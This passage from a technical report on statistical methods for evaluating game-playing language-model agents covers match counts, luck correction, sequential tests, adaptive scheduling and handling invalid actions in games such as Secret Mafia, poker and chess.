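A developer should also avoid playing many matches on only a few seeds. Suppose the results of two matches on the same seed have a correlation of 0.2. If m matches share each seed, the variance of the overall win rate is 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2 times what it would be with a new seed for every match. A test of 100 matches that plays each of 10 seeds 10 times therefore has 2.8 times the variance, and estimates the agent's true win rate about as precisely as 36 matches on different seeds. To compare two versions, it is better to use many seeds and play each one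 once with each version.

### Adjusting poker scores for luck

Poker researchers have also estimated how lucky each player was and subtracted that luck from the score. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) was a response to matches such as one between the program Claudico and four professionals. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

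Their method, AIVAT, needs a value function, a formula or program that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation. At each deal, AIVAT averages this estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt, weighted by their known probabilities. It then subtracts the estimate for the cards actually dealt and adds the difference to the player's score. Suppose an agent's cards are worth 6 chips by this estimate, the average deal is worth 0, and the agent wins 10 chips. The correction is 0 − 6 = −6, so the adjusted score is 10 − 6 = 4 chips.

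Lucky and unlucky deals balance out in the long run, so the corrections average zero. This holds even for a poor value function, which removes less noise but doesn't bias the score.

AIVAT treats the agent's own random choices in the same way. A good poker player bluffs at random, so whether it bluffs in a particular hand is also luck. If the evaluator knows how often the agent would have bluffed in that situation, AIVAT can correct for the choice the agent happened to make. It also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held, since the opponent never saw the agent's cards and would have acted the same way.

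In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68% when a simple poker agent played itself, which leaves about 10% of the variance and is consistent with the tenfold reduction in hands. When the evaluator knows only the probabilities of the cards, AIVAT is equivalent to an older method called MIVAT. In the same form of poker, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by up to about 23%, which means roughly 40% fewer hands are needed.

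The value function also gives an evaluator a way to manipulate the result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, fitted a value function to 10,000 published hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals. Choosing the function that made the scores vary least produced the absurd result that every player won by an enormous margin. By choosing other functions, they could "prove" that any given player had won or that the same player had lost. They conclude that evaluators must choose the value function before seeing the data. They also found that giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain could reduce the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, at some risk of bias.

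Little of this carries over to Mafia or Werewolf. The role draw has known probabilities, so a developer can correct for it, but role quotas already achieve the same thing. Correcting for the agent's own messages is much harder. AIVAT would need the value of every message the agent could have written, weighted by its probability, whereas in poker it needs these values for only a few actions. Message probabilities are even harder to compute for models that reason privately before speaking, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same message.

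Averaging over hidden roles would also help little, because a Detective who reports an investigation would rarely have written the same message as a Villager, whereas a poker player makes the same bet with many different cards. A developer could train a value function to predict the winner from the discussion so far, perhaps on the MindGames logs, but its predictions might reflect errors more than play. Invalid actions affected about half of the Secret Mafia matches in the final stage and more than three-quarters of those on the open ladder.

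### Choosing and freezing opponents

Opponents need quotas for the same reason that roles do. In Mini-Mafia, Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 42 points higher against GPT-4.1 Mini than against Grok 3 Mini. If a simulator chose between those two opponents at random, the choice would account for about 19% of the variance in the results. Playing each opponent equally often removes that source of variance.

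An uncontrolled mix of opponents can also bias the result. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its matches against other teams' agents and 90% against a weak baseline. Its overall win rate is 58% if it plays the baseline in a fifth of its matches, but rises to 74% if it plays the baseline in three-fifths, although the agent hasn't improved. The always-online baselines on the MindGames open ladder allowed the same kind of inflation.

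For the final stage, the organisers matched the teams' agents mainly with each other, held the baselines' ratings fixed, and raised the minimum number of matches from 15 to 50 in Secret Mafia and from 10 to 30 in the other games. *MINDGAMES* reports that these changes made the ratings more informative. The drawback was that, with few agents qualified, the system had few different pairings to choose from.

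Freezing an opponent means keeping its model, prompt and code unchanged. In Plomecka and colleagues' ratings, eight models re-entered with updated game-playing code and gained 21 to 101 points. Fifteen unchanged entries moved by at most 27 points over the same period. A rise of 101 points would increase an agent's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to 64%. If a developer's test opponent improved that much between two tests, an unchanged agent would appear to have become much worse.

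Fixed opponents create a different problem, because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it beats one opponent may only be tuning it to that opponent's habits. RLGaming reported that its fine-tuned Colonel Blotto agents came to rely on countering particular troop allocations, and that its Prisoner's Dilemma agents tended to defect all the time. In the final stage, its small-model agent won 1.9% of 257 Prisoner's Dilemma matches, far below the one-third expected among equal players. The logs don't show how much of this low win rate was due to overfitting.

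To avoid this, Team Odyssean trained against a mixture of agents from different stages of its own training, but training became less stable. In2AI won both divisions across the three games other than Secret Mafia. It trained against a single model, using several prompts to make that opponent aggressive, cooperative or unpredictable, and later added stronger models from several companies.

The same risk applies to a developer who only edits prompts. If the developer revises the prompt twenty times while testing against the three MG-Ref opponents in Colonel Blotto, the win rate against them will probably overstate how well the agent plays against others. Holding out a few opponents and seeds until the final version is ready gives a fairer estimate.

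## How many matches to play and when to stop

The number of matches to play depends on what the developer wants to learn. Measuring one agent's win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 matches, while reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 3,000.

### Matches for a chosen margin

The rough 95% margin of a win rate is m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

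n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

At p = 0.5, the required number of matches is 0.96/m². A margin of 10 points requires 96 matches, 5 points requires 384, and 3 points requires 1,067. These numbers are enough for any win rate. A developer who expects a win rate near 82%, like that of CerebrAI's Secret Mafia agent, needs about 230 matches for a 5-point margin.

A better design also reduces the number of matches needed. With role quotas, RLGaming's early Secret Mafia agent needs about 190 matches instead of 370 for a 5-point margin of error.

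### Matches to detect an improvement

Suppose an old and a new version of an agent each play n matches and win about half of them. Each win rate has variance 0.25/n. The variances add, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). At the conventional 5% level, the difference is statistically significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap d must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So d has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

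d = 2.8 × √(0.5/n), which gives n = 3.92/d² per version

The 80% is called the power of the test. Raising the power to 90% reduces the share of real improvements missed from one in five to one in ten, but takes about a third more matches.

By the same formula, a test with 30 matches per version has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 36 points. If the new version is truly 10 points better, the test detects the improvement only about 12% of the time. When it does, the observed gap is at least 25 points, so the developer will greatly overestimate the improvement.

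### What the matches cost

Plomecka and colleagues publish what Kaggle Game Arena spent on each game at the providers' token prices. Dividing by the number of matches gives an average per match, covering both sides, of about $0.73 for Word Association (a game based on Codenames), $8.26 for chess, and $35 for poker, where a match is 100 hands. The table shows these averages multiplied by the number of matches for both versions.

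| True improvement (points) | Matches per version | Word Association | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | $140 | $1,600 | $6,800 |
| 10 | 392 | $570 | $6,500 | $27,300 |
| 5 | 1,568 | $2,300 | $25,900 | $109,200 |

A developer's own costs may be very different. On the platform's standardised measure, the leading models for their price cost between 0.13 cents and about 28 cents per turn.

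Testing agents in social deduction games takes many tokens because each match is long and the effects of skill are small. The *MINDGAMES* logs contain about 16,900 tokens per Secret Mafia match and 3,600 per Colonel Blotto match. If detecting a better prompt also takes almost six times as many matches in Secret Mafia, as in the earlier example, the test would produce about 27 times as much text as the same test in Colonel Blotto.

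### How many matches benchmarks play

Published benchmarks differ enormously in size. The table applies both formulas to the number of matches per agent, assuming win rates near 50%.

| Benchmark | Matches per agent | Rough 95% margin (points) | Gap detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGames final, three games other than Secret Mafia | at least 30 each | ±18 | 36 |
| MindGames final, Secret Mafia | at least 50 | ±14 | 28 |
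| Foaster, Werewolf | 60 | ±13 | 26 |
| Game Arena, chess | 400 | ±5 | 10 |
| Game Arena, Werewolf | about 31,000 | ±0.6 | 1.1 |

Foaster had seven models play Werewolf, with 10 matches for each pair, and described even this simple set-up as "already costly in tokens". Ten matches give little evidence of which model in a pair is stronger. If all seven models were equally strong, about two of the 21 pairs would still finish with a score of 8–2 or more lopsided by chance. Foaster also publishes separate ratings for werewolves and villagers, each based on about 30 matches per model.

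In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of 11 models play 40 matches. This was enough to separate the two leading Gemini models from the rest, but not from each other. Their ratings were 28 Elo points apart, so the higher-rated one should score about 54% against the other. Detecting that advantage with 80% power would take about 1,200 direct matches if none were drawn.

The 31,472 Werewolf matches gave each of eight models about 31,000 results, assuming the models filled the eight seats equally often. An evaluator needs about 800 matches per model to detect a 7-point gap in win rate, which is about the distance between the first and last models on the platform's preferred rating. Foaster played far fewer matches, but the gaps in its test may have been larger because the two benchmarks used different models and rules.

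### A poker margin at two sample sizes

In poker, the usual score is big blinds won per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Game Arena had each pair of its ten models play 20,000 hands, so each model played 180,000. GPT-5.2 came first with 47 big blinds per 100 hands and a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 54.

An earlier experiment, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. Since the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, we can estimate what it would have been at that length:

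7 × √(180,000 / 3,800) ≈ 48

That margin is wider than 32 of the 45 gaps between pairs of Game Arena's models. The difference between two models has an even wider margin, about 68 if both models have a margin of 48 and their errors are independent. The only gaps larger than that involved GPT-5 mini, which lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands. The other nine models were all within 66 of each other, so a test with 3,800 hands per model would probably have left their order unclear.

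The estimate is rough because the models' margins varied from about 4 to 12, and PokerBattle had a different format. Game Arena also reduced noise by using duplicate poker. As far as its researchers know, no earlier poker benchmark for language models had used duplicate poker, which suggests PokerBattle's real margins were wider.

Greater precision quickly becomes expensive. Halving GPT-5.2's margin to 3.5 would take 720,000 hands. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, cite a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for one poker agent. At that rate, 720,000 hands would cost about $50,000 to $216,000.

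### Why stopping at a good result misleads

Stopping as soon as the results look convincing saves expensive matches but raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer plans 100 matches per version, runs a 5% test after every 20, and stops at the first significant difference. If the versions are equally good, each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of the five gives a false alarm is about 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19%.

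The gap between two equal versions drifts up and down as matches accumulate, so each test is another chance to find a significant difference by luck. The total chance of a false positive over five tests is less than 25% because successive tests share most of their matches. It keeps growing with more tests, and a developer who kept playing and testing indefinitely would eventually get a significant result from two identical agents.

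Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which an evaluator repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result. The false-positive rate was 61%.

Early stopping also exaggerates real improvements. After 20 matches per version, the gap must be at least 31 points to be significant, so a developer who stops there because the result is significant will report an improvement of at least 31 points, even if the true one is 10. Adding 30 matches because a result was "almost significant" has a similar effect, since the developer would have stopped if the first result had been better.

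The simplest remedy is to fix the number of matches in advance, play them all and test once. The developer can still watch for crashes and invalid actions and stop to repair a fault, as long as the repaired agent's match count restarts from zero.

A developer who wants to look at the results several times can plan the looks and use a stricter significance threshold at each. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson calculated such thresholds for medical trials. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, a guide to website experiments, gives nearly the same threshold for ten looks, 1%. For five looks, the threshold is about 1.6%.

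### The sequential test used for chess engines

Chess engine programmers look for much smaller improvements. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 50.3%. A test with a fixed number of games would need about 240,000 of them to detect this gain with 80% power, if none were drawn. Many programmers therefore use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which allows a decision after any game. The programmers' guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains that the old version of the engine plays the new one until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses about the Elo difference.

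For a game without draws, suppose the first hypothesis is that the new version wins 50% of its matches against the old one, and the second is that it wins 60%. The test keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, of the probability of the results under the second hypothesis to their probability under the first. A win is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so each win multiplies the ratio by 1.2. Each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

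The developer chooses two error rates, for instance a 5% chance of accepting a version that is no better (α) and a 20% chance of rejecting one that wins 60% (β). The limits follow from them:

- accept the new version when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16
- keep the old version when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21

On average, this test lasts about 100 matches if the new version's true win rate is 60% and about 70 if the versions are equal. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 150. A single SPRT run can last much longer than average. Changing the alternative hypothesis from a 60% win rate to 55% makes the test about four times as long.

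Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, tests proposed changes on a distributed system, Fishtest. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) that estimates unknown quantities, such as the share of draws, from the games themselves. It analyses games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. If two engines play an opening that strongly favours White, then swap colours and play it again, each will usually win once. Counted separately, the two games look like noise, but the pair is consistently a tie. Stockfish's developers report that analysing pairs saves substantial testing resources. They also state the hypotheses in "normalized Elo", a scale on which the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen limits, not on the openings or the share of draws.

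The decision does not show how large the improvement is. In the example above, accepting the new version does not mean that it wins 60% of its matches, and the win rate observed when the test stops is biased. Fishtest uses a separate formula to estimate the Elo difference after a test ends.

### Betting on the new version

A Secret Mafia match has six seats and its result depends on the other agents, so two versions of an agent can't simply play each other. They can play the same schedule of seeds and seats instead, which gives paired results. *PACE* (2026) describes a sequential test that can use these pairs to decide whether to keep a change to an agent. The test ignores pairs in which both versions won or both lost. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of the remaining pairs.

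The test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, that the new version will win the next informative pair. A correct bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8, as in the SPRT example. The developer accepts the new version when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% error rate. If the match budget runs out first, the developer keeps the old version.

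If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, so the average wealth stays at 1 whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop. The wealth can therefore reach 20 in at most one in twenty experiments, because any more would by themselves push the average above 1. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the term "anytime valid" for tests like this, whose error rate holds at any stopping time.

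How many matches the method saves depends on the true improvement. Suppose the old version wins 40% of its Secret Mafia matches, the two results on each seed are otherwise independent, and the developer bets 10% of the wealth each time. If the new version wins 45%, the developer needs about 1,200 matches per version on average to accept it, which is no fewer than a one-sided fixed-length test needs. If it wins 55%, the developer needs about 240. A fixed-length test planned for a 5-point gain would run to its full length in both cases.

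### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the developer check the results after every match and stop for any reason without invalidating the interval. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of experiments when the number of matches is fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence produces a new interval after each match, and in at least 95% of experiments all of these intervals contain the true value.

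Li and colleagues mainly use a version whose half-width after t matches is

w = σ × √( 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α) )

Here σ is the observed standard deviation of a single result, α is 0.05 for 95% coverage, and ρ sets the sample size at which the intervals are tightest. The developer must choose ρ before the test. For a win rate near 50% and ρ = 0.14, the margins are as follows.

| Matches | Ordinary 95% margin (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
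|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±16.3 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±7.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.9 |

Being able to check the results during the run therefore requires more matches. A 5-point margin takes about 950 matches with the sequence and 384 with a fixed sample. If the developer only wants to estimate a win rate to a given margin, the fixed sample is better, because they can calculate the required number of matches in advance. The sequence is useful for stopping as soon as the interval excludes a particular value, such as the old version's known win rate.

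This formula's guarantee is only approximate for small samples. An exact version needs a limit on how large a single result can be, and that limit gives the interval a minimum width. Win-or-loss results lie between 0 and 1, so the minimum half-width is only about 2 percentage points after 400 matches. The minimum matters much more in poker, where one hand can win or lose a whole stack. Li and colleagues tested both versions with AIVAT, the method for subtracting luck from poker scores, on 15 agent configurations. With the approximate version, unadjusted scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands as adjusted scores to reach a margin of one big blind per hand, but only 1.37 times as many with the exact version.

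Confidence sequences also let outsiders check a result obtained by stopping early. In the leaderboard simulation, recalculating the interval as a confidence sequence at the reported stopping point overturned essentially all the false claims. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the results up to the stopping point, the stopping rule and the settings.

### Kaggle's adaptive scheduler

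When many agents play each other, stopping one comparison early can also free matches for harder ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient model evaluation, describes this as the main advantage of sequential methods, although the savings depend on how difficult the comparisons are. In Game Arena's first tournaments, every pair played the same number of matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this as a limitation because some pairs were very uneven while others remained undecided.

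The scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues describe in November 2026 addresses this. For each game, it fits a strength for every model to all the results so far, using a Bradley-Terry model. It then calculates its confidence that the apparently stronger model of a pair really is stronger:

q = Φ( |d| / √V )

Here d is the difference between the two fitted strengths, V is its approximate variance, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard errors. A difference of zero gives q = 0.5. Up to q = 0.95, the scheduler keeps the pair's full target, which is 20 matches in each seat order for most games and 100 for poker. Above 0.95, it keeps a fraction 1 − x³ of the target, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05. This fraction is 78% at q = 0.98 and 49% at q = 0.99.

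For example, suppose two chess models have played 10 matches in each seat order. If we ignore draws, other opponents and a small correction in the fit, a score of 14–6 gives q ≈ 0.96, which lowers the target only from 20 to 19 matches per order. A score of 16–4 gives q ≈ 0.993 and a target of 6 per order. The pair has already played 10, so the scheduler requests no more matches. It repeats the calculation about every four minutes, and play can resume if the confidence falls.

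By November, the platform had played 147,015 matches among 39 models in ten games. Playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have taken 384,200 matches, so the scheduler avoided 61.7% of them and cut the estimated cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used about 96% of their limit, and pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16%.

Plomecka and colleagues warn that q is a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. For two equal models, q would exceed 0.95 at any single check about 10% of the time, because either model could be ahead by 1.645 standard errors. The scheduler checks repeatedly, so the chance of q exceeding 0.95 at least once is higher. Reducing the target gradually limits the effect of these false signals, since a pair just above 0.95 keeps playing.

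The two team games show how q can be wrong. Each team has two copies of the same model, and the scheduler recorded every match as four results, one for each pairing of opposing players. Counting the same result four times halves the apparent standard error, so a lead of one standard error looks like two and gives q = 0.98 instead of 0.84. In simulations of Word Association, correcting the count reduced the savings from 79.6% to 69.2% and the share of confident pairs in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. Savings in the other eight games, which the mistake did not affect, were 61.9%.

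### What early stopping did to the rankings

Plomecka and colleagues tested what the skipped matches might have changed by replaying the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches. They did this 200 times, with each pair's matches in a random order. The scheduler needed 1,462 matches on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of matches evenly gave 97.9%. The scheduler found the same top five every time, while the even spread did so 54.5% of the time.

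This comparison somewhat favours the scheduler, because it played the closest pairs to their limit and so used exactly the same matches for those pairs as the reference tournament. The scheduler was also no better at identifying the winner. The top two models were only 6.7 Elo points apart in that tournament, and the scheduler ranked the runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47% for the even spread.

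Simulations with known strengths avoid the problem of shared matches. With 30 models, a full tournament ordered 98.1% of pairs correctly, and the scheduler ordered 97.4% correctly with 71% fewer matches.

The ratings changed more than the ranking did. In another simulation, the researchers removed each model from the ten-game leaderboard and added it again as if it were new. The three strongest models ended 61 to 71 Elo points below their original ratings. Replacing the random results with expected scores barely changed this, so noise was not the cause. The simulated scheduler stopped after two matches against a much weaker or stronger opponent and concentrated on opponents of similar strength. A model's strength differs from game to game, so its overall rating depends on which matches it plays, and the many close matches pulled that rating toward the middle. The live system played about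 seven matches in each uneven pairing, so the effect is probably smaller there.

Adaptive scheduling also pulls raw win rates toward 50%, because agents play most of their matches against close rivals.

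## When to leave an unstable game out

When a game needs more matches than a developer can run, the developer can leave it out of local evaluation, as team Odyssean did with Secret Mafia because the game is highly stochastic. *MINDGAMES* mentions the exclusion when describing the team's entry for the other three games. Those games were ranked separately, so a Secret Mafia result could not have changed that entry's place. But Odyssean also entered a Secret Mafia agent, which finished third of seven in the Efficient division.

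The Odyssean agent's third place is weak evidence that the exclusion did no harm. The agent won 46.2% of its 106 matches, with a rough 95% range of 37% to 56%, while the agent ranked just below it won 48.4% of 122. The Odyssean agent did stand out for reliability, taking no invalid actions in any match.

The same team had a much worse result in Colonel Blotto, a much simpler game. Its small-model agent forfeited 77 of 79 final-stage matches and won one. Ten local matches would almost certainly have revealed a fault this common, if it also occurred on the team's own machines. A game's noisiness is a poor guide to whether an agent needs testing in it.

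### Noise and invalid actions

"Stochasticity" can cover two different problems: noise, which shrinks as matches accumulate, and invalid actions, whose effect on the results does not average out.

What an invalid action does depends on the game.

| Game | Effect of an invalid action | Final-stage matches with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The simulator replaces it with "cooperate" | 0% |
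| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the player loses the match | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the match; other malformed actions lose a turn | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for an invalid vote, then the player leaves the game; the simulator silently corrects invalid Doctor and Detective actions | 50.3% |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma partly reflects the rules. An agent that never produced a readable decision would count as a perfect cooperator.

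In Secret Mafia, one forfeit can decide the match. If the Mafia kill someone on the first night and a villager forfeits the next day by casting invalid votes, the Mafia win before the village has voted anyone out. This fits the organisers' finding that terminated matches lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal match.

These early endings underlie the error-survival confound, in which agents rank highly by outlasting other players that make errors. Errors occurred in 129 of the 130 matches played by RLGaming's top-ranked agent, but it caused them in only 4. Most of these errors did not end anyone's game, but another player forfeited in 61 of the matches. The second-placed agent, from team Tungsten, played 132 matches. Errors occurred in 131 of them, and the agent caused errors in 10. There were 63 forfeits by other players.

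*MINDGAMES* proposes two warning signs for any game: more than roughly 30% of matches contain an error, and the median terminated match ends before half its expected length. When a game shows both, the organisers would read its ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures. Secret Mafia shows both. Codenames exceeds the 30% threshold, but its failures came after three to four turns, a larger share of a normal match than in Secret Mafia. The organisers treat the Codenames ranking as a mixture of skill and error avoidance.

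These thresholds are a rule of thumb. The organisers chose them to fit the four games they had already classified, and nobody has yet tested them on other games. The error rate counts both harmless slips, such as a Doctor trying to protect a dead player, and forfeits that decide the match, so a developer can learn more by counting the forfeits separately.

### One small pool with almost no clean matches

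Across both divisions, 438 of the 882 final-stage Secret Mafia matches (49.7%) contained no error, yet each of the top five Efficient agents played in only one such match. This is possible because the Efficient agents played in a single small pool. The seven ranked agents have 798 recorded results in total, which at six seats per match is about 133 matches, or about 150 if we allow for players who died before completing a turn. With seven agents for six seats, almost every agent was in almost every match, so their records largely cover the same matches, and the one error-free match in each record is probably the same match.

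A few agents caused most of the errors. The agent from team Order of the Phoenix took invalid actions in 111 of its 132 matches, and another player took one in 92 of them. The top four agents combined caused errors in at most 25 matches, so the other two agents in the pool must have caused most of the remaining errors. The Unlimited division played the other 730 or so matches, and nearly 60% of those had no errors.

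Secret Mafia's instability came largely from the pool of agents, so a developer can keep the game in a local test by choosing reliable opponents, as MG-Ref does.

The shared pool also limits how much the confound can explain. The top four agents all had errors in about 99% of their matches and forfeits by other agents in 43% to 48%. RLGaming's agent won 73% of its matches and Odyssean's won 46%, a gap too large for noise alone. Other agents' errors were equally common in both agents' matches, so they probably don't account for most of the gap. Error survival better explains why all four finished above the Phoenix agent, which forfeited 43 matches and won 14%. It also means that 73% is not a reliable estimate of how often RLGaming's agent would beat opponents that follow the rules.

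### Deciding from a pilot

Before dropping a game, a developer can run a pilot of about 30 matches. In Secret Mafia, a pilot of that size would produce about half a million tokens of text if its matches were as long as the average MindGames match.

The pilot cannot show whether a new version is better. With 15 matches per version, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of 18 points. The developer has to decide how large an improvement would matter and use the formula from the previous section to check whether the full budget allows enough matches to detect it. With 200 matches per version, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 14 points. If prompt changes usually raise the win rate by about five points, Secret Mafia is not useful for choosing between prompts at that budget. The developer can still use it to check for large drops, since 100 matches per version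 are enough to detect a 20-point drop with 80% power.

The pilot is better at showing whether play, rather than errors, decides the matches. For each match, the developer records every invalid action and timeout, which agent caused it, on which turn, and whether it removed a player or ended the match. Errors in 15 of 30 matches give a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 67%, which is entirely above the organisers' 30% mark. Errors in 9 of 30 give about 17% to 48%, so the true rate could be above or below the mark. If most errors come from one opponent, it is better to replace that opponent than to drop the game.

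A developer who combines several games into one score also needs to know how the noisy game affects the total.

### A noisy game in an equal-weight average

Suppose a developer compares two versions of an agent on three fairly stable games, with 100 matches per version in each, and keeps the version with the higher average win rate. The new version's true win rate is 6 percentage points higher in each game. For win rates near 50%, the measured difference in one game has a variance of 50 squared percentage points, or a standard error of 7.1 points. The average difference over the three games has a variance of 3 × 50/9 ≈ 16.7, or a standard error of 4.1 points. The true gain is therefore 6/4.1 ≈ 1.47 standard errors, and the developer keeps the better version 93% of the time.

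Suppose the developer adds Secret Mafia, where the new version is 2 points better, but can run only 25 matches per version. The measured difference in that game has a variance of 200, compared with 150 for the other three games combined. The true average gain falls to (6 + 6 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5 points, and its standard error rises to √((150 + 200)/16) ≈ 4.7. The developer now keeps the better version only 86% of the time, even though the new version is better in all four games and the test uses more matches.

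| Test | Chance of keeping the better version |
|---|---|
| Three stable games | 93% |
| Three stable games, with the 25 extra matches per version spread over them | 94% |
| All four games with equal weight, 25 Secret Mafia matches per version | 86% |
| All four games with equal weight, 142 Secret Mafia matches per version | 93% |
| All four games, 25 Secret Mafia matches per version, with 8% of the weight on Secret Mafia | 93% |

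At 25 matches per version, adding Secret Mafia makes the choice more reliable only if the new version is more than about 9.5 points better at it. If the true gain is 2 points, the developer needs about 142 matches per version to keep the game from making the choice less reliable.

The 8% comes from weighting each game by the inverse of its variance, which gives noisy results less influence. Competition organisers also use unequal weights, though not necessarily because of noise. In AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* for the Orak Game Agent Challenge, the winner of the small-model track scored 0.860 in the puzzle game 2048, 0.186 in Mario, 0.095 in Pokémon and 0 in StarCraft II. A plain average would be 0.285, but the weighted score was 0.185, so 2048 had at most about 22% of the weight.

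### What an exclusion can hide

The calculation assumed that the new version is at least slightly better at Secret Mafia. If it is instead 20 points worse, perhaps because the new prompt makes it reveal its role, its true average over the four games is slightly lower than the old version's. The new version still wins a comparison on the three stable games 93% of the time. Giving Secret Mafia 8% of the weight only reduces this to about 85%.

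If Secret Mafia is left out, a developer who cares about deception and deduction cannot make up for it with more Colonel Blotto matches. Reporting Secret Mafia separately keeps its noise out of the average and still lets developers notice a large drop. MindGames did this by giving the game its own track.

The timing of the exclusion also matters, because dropping a game after seeing the results can bias the comparison. Suppose two versions are equally strong in four games, each version plays 100 matches per game, and the developer drops whichever game looks worst for the new version. The worst of the four differences is on average about one standard error, or 7 points, below zero. Since the expected average across all four games is zero, the new version will appear about 2.4 points better on average in the remaining three.

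A developer can avoid this bias by writing down the criterion before comparing the versions and making sure it doesn't depend on which version won. For example, the criterion could be to leave out any game in which more than 30% of pilot matches include a forfeit. "The Secret Mafia results looked unreliable" wouldn't qualify, because a developer is more likely to say so after a disappointing result.

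### Clean matches and missing matches

A developer who keeps an unstable game but counts only the matches without errors removes the agent's own failures from its record. Odyssean's Colonel Blotto agent won 1 of 79 matches, or 1.3%. Excluding its 77 forfeits would leave two matches and raise its win rate to 50%.

Keeping only clean matches distorts the result even if the errors are harmless and the agent causes none of them. Under the random-voting model from earlier in the report, the village wins 2/15 of Secret Mafia matches, about 13.3%, and always needs two days of voting to do so. The Mafia win 3/5 of all matches on the first day and another 4/15 on the second. Suppose that each day has a 40% chance of containing an invalid action, which the simulator corrects without any effect on play. A one-day match is then clean 60% of the time and a two-day match 36% of the time. The village's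 win rate in clean matches is

(2/15 × 0.36) / (3/5 × 0.60 + 2/5 × 0.36) ≈ 9.5%

In this example, about half the matches are clean, close to the share in the MindGames final. The filter lowers the village's apparent win rate by almost four points because longer matches are more likely to include an error. A developer can publish the clean-match win rate as a supplement, but the main figure should include every match that started.

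Timeouts raise the same problem. When an agent timed out, MindGames discarded the match without logging it, rather than treating the timeout as an invalid action, so the released data do not show how often this happened or to which agents. It probably affected some agents more than others. Team CerebrAI reported an average response time of 3.2 seconds, while team DeceptionNet said competitors that relied heavily on language models took more than 40 seconds.

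Suppose a developer starts 100 matches, 10 of them time out, and the agent wins 54 of the other 90. Leaving out the timeouts gives a win rate of 60%. If the agent would have lost all ten missing matches, the true rate is 54%, and if it would have won them all, it is 64%. An agent that thinks longest when it is in trouble will time out mostly in matches that are going badly, so the true rate may well be toward the lower end of that range. The developer can count timeouts caused by the agent as losses if the competition does so, or publish both the 54% and 64% figures.

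### Repairing the game

A developer can often fix invalid actions more easily than work around them. About 80% of the Secret Mafia failures in the final stage were outputs that the simulator could not parse, and the rest were readable but illegal. A program can catch both kinds before they reach the simulator by checking that the output names a living player and, if it doesn't, prompting the model again with a list of valid targets.

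*AutoHarness* (2026) automates this work by having a language model write and revise the code that connects an agent to a game. After 1 to 57 learning steps, the code reached a 100% legal-action rate in TextArena games such as Battleship, Blackjack, Breakthrough and a version of Colonel Blotto. Legal actions can still be bad ones, but a loss then reflects the agent's play rather than a formatting error such as a missing bracket.

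Free text is harder to check. Every recorded Codenames error in the final stage was an illegal clue. Team STARS had its agent write code to filter its clues, but the agent still gave illegal ones in 17 of 69 matches, more often than the other two leading small-model agents.

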